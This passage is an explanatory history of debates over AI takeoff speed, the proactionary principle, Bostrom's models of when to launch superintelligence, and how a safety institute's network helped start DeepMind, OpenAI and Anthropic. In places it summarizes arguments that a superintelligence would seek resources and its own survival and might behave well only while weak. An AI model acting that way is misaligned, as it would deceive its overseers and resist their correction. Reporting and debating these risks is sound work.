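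Yudkowsky thought the past was a poor guide because no earlier process had been able to improve its own means of improvement. Genes evolve, but with rare exceptions such as sex, they do not change how natural selection works. Scientists improve their theories and instruments with brains much like those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part to hold it back. He admitted that a weak AI would get nowhere, and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

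Hanson said the theory that changes to the improving process matter most was untested, and he tried to test it against history. If it were true, he reasoned, those changes should coincide with the times when growth sped up, but they mostly didn't. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were changes of this kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and their writing did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into a few remarks. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused the speed-ups of the past, anyone should worry that the next one would.

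If a machine that redesigns itself is unlike anything before it, Yudkowsky's critics cannot use history to rule out a sudden takeoff, and he cannot use it as evidence for one.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team much like the AGI projects of the time would find some deep new insights, combine them with published research, and work in private until their AI could reprogram itself. He told the audience that Hanson was the strongest critic of this idea by about an order of magnitude.

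Events have favoured Hanson in the dispute over whether a small project in a basement could overtake the rest of the world. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 came from several large companies that competed for customers, built on one another's published methods and trained their models on vast amounts of human writing. This looks more like the result of thousands of small contributions than of a few deep insights. OmegaClaw also tends to break itself, which fits Hanson's 2008 warning that the mere ability to rewrite oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it usefully.

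The evidence on recursion is more mixed. OmegaClaw is just as consistent with Yudkowsky's chimpanzee analogy, since both men expected little from a weak system that edits itself. But language models have become good at mathematics, programming and engineering, which Goertzel cited in 2026 as his main reason to expect a rapid takeoff. Recursive self-improvement requires these skills, and a large company can pursue it as easily as a small team in a basement. Yudkowsky's argument also no longer depends on the winner being small or secretive, as the word *anyone* in his book's title indicates. Hanson could therefore be right about who builds superintelligence, and it would be no safer.

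Hanson has since offered a more general reason for calm. He argues that large organisations are already superintelligent compared with a single person, and that competition keeps them tolerable and may do the same for AIs. An online reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, grants that organisations are somewhat superintelligent but predicts that AIs will be much more so, and concludes that our success in managing groups of humans is very little evidence about AIs. It identifies rapid takeoff as a huge crux, the same question the two men began with. Organisations are also made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and go home, and a company staffed by machines would lack these restraints.

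### More and the price of caution

More's objection began as a general view about technology, which he worked out with other transhumanists. He based the rule in *The Proactionary Principle* largely on a 2004 Extropy Institute summit, whose keynote participants included Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. When More (2005) posted a near-final version to the Extropians list in November 2005, he described it as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that society should restrain an activity that might do serious harm even before anyone has proved that it will.

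Max More started instead from people's freedom to innovate, which the archived encyclopaedia article *Proactionary principle* quotes him as calling "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Under his principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the available science, not popular perception, and consider the harm the restriction would do, including the benefits people would miss. The restriction should also be in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

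Suppose a new surgical technique has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people over the next few years and a 60 per cent chance of saving 500. On average, a ban would prevent 100 deaths and cause 300. A strict reader of the precautionary principle might still ban the technique, because the possible harm is serious and nobody has ruled it out, but More would allow it. The people who die because of a ban are harder to notice than the victims of a failed operation, and much of the appeal of More's principle is that it requires regulators to count them.

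But this method does not always favour freedom. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a small probability can outweigh a great deal of lost progress. The method alone therefore can't explain More's opposition to restricting AI, which most likely comes from two supporting rules that Econlib (2007) quotes with approval. The first gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones. The second is to judge the risks of technology on the same basis as natural risks, which for an Extropian include ageing. Under these rules, diseases that already kill people every day take priority over the hypothetical threat of AI.

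The rule about proven threats is sensible for most technologies, because people can observe the first accidents and respond. It fails if the first serious accident kills everyone, because the threat is then proven too late for anyone to respond. The freedom to experiment, which More's principle protects, has the same problem. Experiments are useful because people learn from the ones that go wrong, and nobody could learn from one that killed everyone.

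More applied his approach to AI in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". Its subtitle promised a balanced approach, so he was at least willing to discuss the danger. In a reply, *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) praised the essay but complained that it seemed to offer only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. The complaint seems fair, especially as More's own principle asks for proportionate measures, which allows many options between a ban and a race.

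In 2025, More began a series about the Singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". The titles recall his 1998 doubt about a sudden leap beyond human intelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (January 2026) reported that More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all once active on the Extropians list, had met online to debate AI.

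According to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of what appears to be the same debate, More asked why an AI would not settle for a good enough result, or trade one goal off against another, as people do. He also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. The last claim is the riskiest, since a single real discovery would refute it. His points about language models also apply to only one kind of AI, and a different kind could still be dangerous. His question about good enough results is more interesting. A machine that wanted only a thousand paperclips might stop there, but it might also spend forever checking its count and making sure nobody could take them away.

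Sandberg took a middle position. He thought several imperfect layers of defence might be safe enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, though he conceded they would eventually fail. Yudkowsky replied that his book's title did not say AI "might maybe possibly kill you".

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the Singularity, belonged to the movement's wider circle more than to its mailing lists. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extrapolated from the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He expects people to merge gradually with their machines, leaving no separate race of AIs to fear. Goertzel wrote in 2004 that Kurzweil sometimes made the world after the Singularity sound much like the present one with "funkier technology" and without death, disease or poverty.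 Goertzel accepted the 2029 date but told Kurzweil that he had underestimated how fast things would move afterwards. Goertzel now expects the step from human-level AI to the Singularity to take one to three years, rather than the sixteen Kurzweil predicted.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was to treating graphs of computing power as "the fundamental reality and all else a mere shadow", a habit he called "Kurzweilian" in his half of the debate with Hanson. Progress that is smooth while humans do the engineering need not stay smooth once machines do it. He also told the audience in 2011 that the institute's argument did not depend on technological progress accelerating, because steady progress would eventually produce a self-improving AI.

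Bill Hibbard, another writer on superintelligence, disagreed with Yudkowsky's early plans about who should be in charge. According to Goertzel, Hibbard wanted an American-style democratic process to choose the ethical principles that would guide humanity into the new era. In 1999, Yudkowsky had rejected any such vote, saying these were engineering questions. Goertzel was not sure democracy was the best method, but he also did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide.

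Goertzel, Hanson, More and Kurzweil each deny a different step in the case for waiting.

| Who | What he denies | What he grants |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | That people must know how to make AGI safe before they build it | A takeoff within about a year of human-level AI; some risk of extinction |
| Hanson | That one project will leap far ahead of the rest | Very fast economic growth |
| More | That an unproven danger justifies holding back research | That restrictions can be right if they are in proportion to the risk |
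| Kurzweil | That superintelligence will arrive suddenly and as something separate from people | Human-level AI by 2029 |

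## How can the same premises support both speed and delay?

Two people can agree that superintelligence might end ageing and open a vast future, or might kill everyone, and still disagree about when to build it. If everyone who could ever live counts equally, even a very long delay is worth a slightly better chance of success. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it makes the launch noticeably safer, because about 60 million of them will die during that year. Nobody knows how much safer a delay would make it.

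### The cost of every second

The best-known argument for patience begins as an argument for haste. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live on the starlight that now goes to waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have at least sketched, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating one human mind might take 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could live there at once is then

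10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each simulated person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also gave a figure based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, raising the chance that it happens by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or ten million years. So Bostrom wrote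 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of "over 10 million years".

In a 2002 paper, he had defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under the second half of this definition, an unbreakable tyranny could count as a catastrophe even if everyone survived, and so could giving up advanced technology forever. A temporary pause does not count, however long it lasts. People who want to slow AI down can therefore cite the definition against reckless development, while people who want to speed it up can cite it against a permanent ban.

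The meaning of Bostrom's title has since shifted towards caution. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss from never reaching the stars, or from doing so badly, rather than the loss from arriving late.

The figure of ten million years depends on giving distant years full weight. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even if the future were discounted somewhat, but at a steady discount of only 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about a hundred present years, and the ten million years shrink to one or two. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because it treats people as less important merely for being born later.

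The figure also doesn't mean that anyone should wait so long. If other dangers, such as engineered diseases, carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the point that the delay was supposed to gain. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these background dangers against the danger of the launch. In this kind of model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would rationally accept a higher risk.

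### If only people now alive count

Bostrom saw in 2003 that his case for patience relied on counting people who do not exist yet. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if, roughly, it counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On such a view, extinction is bad because it shortens existing lives, by some 40 years on average, and not because later generations are never born. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as world poverty or disease.

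The stakes are much higher if some people now alive might live to enjoy the vast future, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. They could miss it by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrived, so they would have to balance safety against speed. In his 2000 argument about his grandparents, Yudkowsky considered only the second danger.

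A rough sum shows how the balance might work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Rounded to 60 million, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 per cent.

If superintelligence would have saved all these people, a year's delay costs 0.73 per cent of humanity. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.73 percentage points saves the same number on average, so at that point the delay breaks even. The sum assumes a good deal:

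- Only people alive today count, and each counts the same at nine or at ninety.
- Superintelligence is ready to launch today, and will at once either save everyone or kill everyone.
- Nobody it saves dies later or suffers a fate worse than death.
- Ordinary medicine makes no progress in the meantime, and nobody can revive the dead.
- Waiting changes nothing except the number of ordinary deaths and the risk at launch.

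It also slightly overstates the harm of waiting. If launching today carries a 20 per cent risk, the people who die during the delay would have had only an 80 per cent chance of rescue, so the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points. At a 50 per cent risk, their chance of rescue would have been only 50 per cent, and the break-even point falls below 0.4.

Safety research may also achieve most of what it can in its first few years. For example, if the risk starts at 20 per cent, a delay might cut it by four percentage points in the first year, two in the second, one in the third, and so on.

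| Years of delay | Risk at launch | Expected survivors among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.56 billion |
| 1 | 16% | 6.84 billion |
| 3 | 13% | 6.98 billion |
| 10 | 12% | 6.70 billion |
| 20 | 12% | 6.23 billion |

Three years is the best delay. The fourth would cut the risk by half a point and needs to cut it by more than 0.6. A delay of 20 years does worse than launching at once, even though the launch is much safer. (The table keeps the death rate constant. It would really rise as today's population aged, which makes the long delays worse still.)

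Delay can also bring dangers. If each year of delay carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills a quarter of humanity, it adds another 0.25 percentage points to the expected loss of life, and the year must now cut the risk from AI by about one point to break even. If a race to launch is just as likely to start the war, the break-even point doesn't change, because only the difference between delaying and racing matters.

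Concentrated power is harder to include in the calculation. Enforcing a delay might take a global authority with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny kills nobody, it doesn't change the result, even though it would matter to the people living under it. For someone who counts future generations, the tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance of it could cancel a full percentage point of added safety.

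### Bostrom's model of 2026

Bostrom's working paper makes this calculation in far more detail, again for existing people only. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

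His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, people could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

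which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Most of this depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. "Never" is also an easy opponent, since even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom notes, seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually.

His next model asks how long to wait. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, so that at 10 per cent a year a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18, then 16.2. These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

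| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research moves very fast, it is soon done, and if it moves very slowly, waiting for it is usually not worthwhile. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

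One simplification makes many of these waits much too short. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom has them die at a constant rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. The actual rate is about 0.73 per cent, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. For a decision about the next few years, the actual rate is the relevant one. His formula for the best wait is

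*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the speed of safety progress (0.105 for 10 per cent a year), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and *m*₀ at 0.025, it gives eight months. With *m*₀ at 0.0073, it gives between eleven and twelve years, or perhaps ten if one allows for an ageing population. So even someone who cares only about existing people may have reason to wait a decade.

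The answers depend just as much on what people want. In all four of the following cases, the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by 1 per cent a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best choice is to launch at once. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year of their lives, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. If people also dislike gambling with the years they already have, it rises to 4.4 years.

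Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. He assumes that the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause between having AGI and deploying it usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow, so the advice depends heavily on those guesses. In a version where people can also hurry the arrival of AGI, doing so is often the best choice, because the period of faster safety research then starts sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to the old, the ill and the poor, who have least to lose, would generally bring the launch forward further.

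He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work might shift to the military, or computers might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when rivals catch up, but he thinks today's leads last only a few months. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

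### The replies

Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where most of the critics objected to his choice of whom and what to count. Jan Kulveit argued that the model leaves out things existing people want besides long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. He also predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague endorsement of acceleration. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end.

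The commenter habryka described indifference to everyone not yet born as "deeply sociopathic", and said that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to stake humanity on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom's numbers support this, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more, on average, than 40 years for certain. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and was exploring what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He thought that governments in practice care even less about the distant future and about foreigners. The answer is fair, but some of the paper's conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, read as if they applied under any ethical view.

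The most useful reply quantified the objection. It rebuilt Bostrom's model on the assumption that people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Launching immediately was no longer the best choice in any of the cases where it had been. (The reply also identified an error in Bostrom's table, which gave a wait of 14.3 years instead of 31.4.) A small concern for future generations therefore changes the answer about as much as correcting the death rate does.

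A commenter called cousin_it argued that an AI controlled by a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. A model whose only outcomes are survival and extinction leaves out that risk. Including it would strengthen the case for waiting if the extra time reduced it.

Several readers thought that Bostrom had neglected other ways to save the living, including cryonics, which Extropians had long favoured. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, or later revive people frozen today, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer delay. But he pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly.

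### Values and facts

Some of the disagreements are about values, and evidence cannot settle them. They include whether people who do not yet exist count, whether a year of life matters less if it is far in the future, and how much of a sure 40 years of life someone should risk for a possible 1,400. Other disagreements are about facts, however hard those are to find out. They include how large the risk is, how fast research would reduce it, whether a pause would hold, and what else might go wrong during one.

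For short delays, the decision depends more on facts about the risk than on values. If waiting adds no other dangers, someone who counts all future people should wait another year if doing so cuts the risk by more than a tiny amount, and someone who counts only existing people should wait if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Their values lead to different decisions only when the cut falls between those two amounts. Both should wait if a year of research would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 16, and neither has a reason to wait if it would not cut the risk at all.

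The people in this dispute disagree about the facts by much more than 0.7 points. Yudkowsky believes that launching soon would almost certainly cause extinction. Goertzel believes that safety comes from building AI, which would imply that a halt would reduce the risk very little. Even if they agreed completely about whose lives count, they could still give opposite advice about whether to go ahead next year.

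Values matter much more for a delay of several decades. Most of today's adults would die during a 50-year wait, so only a very large gain in safety could justify it for their sake, but a small gain would be enough for someone who counts every future generation. If superintelligence really is the only way to end ageing and reach the vast future, giving it up for ever is hard to defend on either view unless the launch is almost certain to fail.

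## How did a safety institute's network help to start the AGI companies?

The Singularity Institute helped to start the AGI companies mainly by introducing people. Two researchers from London met the investor Peter Thiel through its yearly conference, and he backed their new company, DeepMind, in 2010. The researchers meant to build AGI before anyone else and to make it safe. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later adopted much the same plan, each group partly because it did not trust the one before it. After 2020, the institute's leaders decided that nobody would learn to make superintelligence safe in time, and they now want governments to stop everyone from building it.

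### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had hoped that Silicon Valley's millionaires would eventually pay for his work. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and by the end of the year it had found one in Thiel, who had made his fortune as a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched other people's gifts up to a total of $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the matching drive closed.

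This was little money for Thiel but a lot for the institute. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than the whole of Thiel's match. (The institute made her its chief compliance officer.)

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, organised it with Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel. The speakers included More, Drexler and Bostrom, who had Extropian ties, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had none. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, alternating between New York and San Francisco from 2009. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman spoke at the last one.

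Yudkowsky had set up SL4 to keep out people who still found superintelligence shocking. The Summits admitted them, as well as reporters, university scientists and investors. With that audience, it was harder to work out a theory of Friendly AI at the Summits than on SL4, but much easier to raise money for a company.

### How DeepMind found an investor

Shane Legg, one of the two researchers, already knew the institute's circle. He had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and in 2008 he was arguing about optimisers in the comments under Yudkowsky's essays. But Kurzweil, not Yudkowsky, had convinced him that AGI was coming. Legg told Patel in an October 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed this belief around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned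 that this growth would make it more and more profitable to find algorithms that could use them, and that in the 2020s such algorithms could learn from more data than a person meets in a lifetime. In 2011 he published a forecast for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028.

Legg's doctoral thesis of 2008 proposed a measure of intelligence. An agent π earns a score V in each possible environment μ, such as a game or a puzzle, and its intelligence is the weighted sum

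Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more. One that takes ten extra bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, however, and Legg never found a reason to prefer one language to the rest. He now uses a plainer standard, whether a machine can do the mental tasks that people typically can. His formula also treats the rewards as part of the environment, so an agent can score highly whatever it is rewarded for. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of an optimiser, and Legg was worried about it for similar reasons.

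He did not think the institute would solve the problem. In 2009 he wrote that it seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated design that someone could prove correct, and that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" almost guaranteed failure. He proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent organisation that would fund several teams and drop those that made no progress. Researchers would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible. This is the earliest clear statement of the plan to build AGI first and safely. The plan's weak point is that a team has to recognise when to shift to safety, and its rivals have to give it time to do so.

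On Halloween that year, Legg spoke about machine superintelligence to 50 people at Birkbeck, a London college. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) treats the last of his 43 slides as the climax. That slide offered "a vision of the early 2020's" that Legg called the Halloween Scenario.

The next year Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. The fullest account of how they found funding is Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history, *The Infinity Machine*. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's book, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, gives a shorter version in which Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing.

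Much of this account may be what the founders remembered after they became famous, since Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The list of speakers supports the setting, because it shows that Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010. It seems well established that they reached Thiel through the Summit. Yudkowsky probably introduced them to him personally, though the evidence for this is memory.

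Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to create Skype and gave money to the institute, says that his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent, though people often call him a founding investor. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it, but that by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more.

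Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but Hassabis shared one of its assumptions, that the safest way to superintelligence was a "singleton", with one group in control and nobody racing it. He imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research centre to finish building it together. This was similar to Yudkowsky's Plan, with its rented supercomputer and basement laboratory. In 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, mostly to get enough computing power. Facebook had offered more money, but he decided that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

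The safety half of the plan started slowly. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up ordinary AI research would hurt his career. Legg thinks a machine should handle hard ethical choices as a careful person would, by listing its options, predicting where each leads and judging them by principles that people have specified. Patel asked repeatedly how anyone would make sure it followed those principles and not others it had read about. Legg answered that people would have to question it at length and keep checking its reasoning. Those checks may catch a machine with bad goals, but people would still need a way to give it good ones in the first place, which Legg agreed was "the challenge".

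### A book and a grudge

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the institute's argument to readers who had never heard of SL4. Bostrom combined the orthogonality thesis with arguments that a superintelligence would want resources and its own survival whatever its goal, and that it might behave well only while it was weak. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, for reading drafts.

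Musk and Altman made these statements before they founded OpenAI in December 2015, so the statements are better evidence than anything the founders said later. They show that both men had come to share the fear of superintelligence, but they don't explain why someone with that fear would set up a laboratory to build it, especially after Bostrom had warned that a race would tempt every side to skimp on safety.

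In May 2015 Altman told Musk, in an email that came out in a later lawsuit, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way about superweapons in 2000. Both arguments depend on the premise that nobody can stop the technology, and neither man had tried very hard to stop it.

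Musk also had a grudge, having tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost to Google. He had quarrelled at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. In Mallaby's account, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman then attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and used what they heard about its plans to set up a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed. This is largely Hassabis's version, but the sequence of events is not in doubt, and it shows how much the singleton plan depended on ambitious people agreeing who should be in charge. Thiel was also among OpenAI's first backers.

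### Anthropic's founders and their quarrel with the institute

Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, with more emphasis on safety. His ties to the safety community go back much further, and several are on record from the time:

- Legg has known him since about 2005, and they have talked on and off about AGI safety.
- In 2011 he joined a phone conversation with Tallinn and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, at the start of a long correspondence about whether the institute's work made sense.
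- Christopher Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the last Singularity Summit in October 2012.
- In October 2013 Amodei, Karnofsky and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about the institute's plans.
- Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021.

At a 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another they couldn't believe what the institute was doing, and added, "That's a bad strategy." He also conceded that he didn't really know what it was doing or why. So Amodei knew the institute's case years before he ran a laboratory, but he had doubts about its methods, and it would be wrong to call him its disciple.

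Money from AI safety funders also went to OpenAI. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the deal. The foundation also gave the institute several grants, but the largest, in 2020, was $7.7 million.

Anthropic's caution did not slow its rivals. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had one but was holding it back. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

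### Did Yudkowsky speed up AGI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI may kill everyone, but the claim still deserves an answer.

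The reason about DeepMind is the best supported. Legg remembers AGI as a fringe term, and few investors would have listened to him in 2010. But Thiel's exit limits how much the introduction can have mattered. If AI companies were too mainstream for him by late 2012, DeepMind could presumably have found other money around then. Without Yudkowsky, DeepMind might have started two or three years later, or smaller, or inside a university.

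His part in OpenAI is harder to judge, because it runs mostly through Bostrom and through DeepMind. Bostrom drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work, but he was never simply his pupil. He had doubted that a superintelligence must be moral while Yudkowsky was still sure of it, and might well have written some such book anyway. As for DeepMind, suppose for illustration that it had an even chance of failing without the introduction, that OpenAI had an even chance of never starting without DeepMind, and that large language models had an even chance of coming years later without OpenAI. The chance that removing Yudkowsky would have delayed them by this route is then

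½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

The halves are invented, but any chain of this kind looks firmer when one tells it backwards from the result.

The technical history also counts against Altman. Much of the money came into AI after 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest for recognising pictures. Legg pointed out to Patel that DeepMind had nothing to do with this. He thinks DeepMind did accelerate AI, "maybe" by "a bit", but that much of it would have happened soon anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but his 2001 forecast relied on computing power and data, which did not depend on the Singularity Summits.

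Without Yudkowsky, neural networks would probably have taken off at about the same time, and one or more large technology companies would have set out to build AGI in the 2010s. Today's systems might have arrived a year or two later. His absence would perhaps have made a larger difference to AI safety. When GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* surveyed the field, the institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and the largest gift it described was $10 million from Musk. One persistent person can matter a great deal in a field that small, and without him the AGI companies might have started slightly later and had fewer people who had thought about what could go wrong.

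### The institute stops trying to build it

While people in its network were founding companies, the institute withdrew from public life. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of it on LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. That December the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, and on 30 January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had not yet given up its old ambition, and its 2013 mission statement still included, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals".

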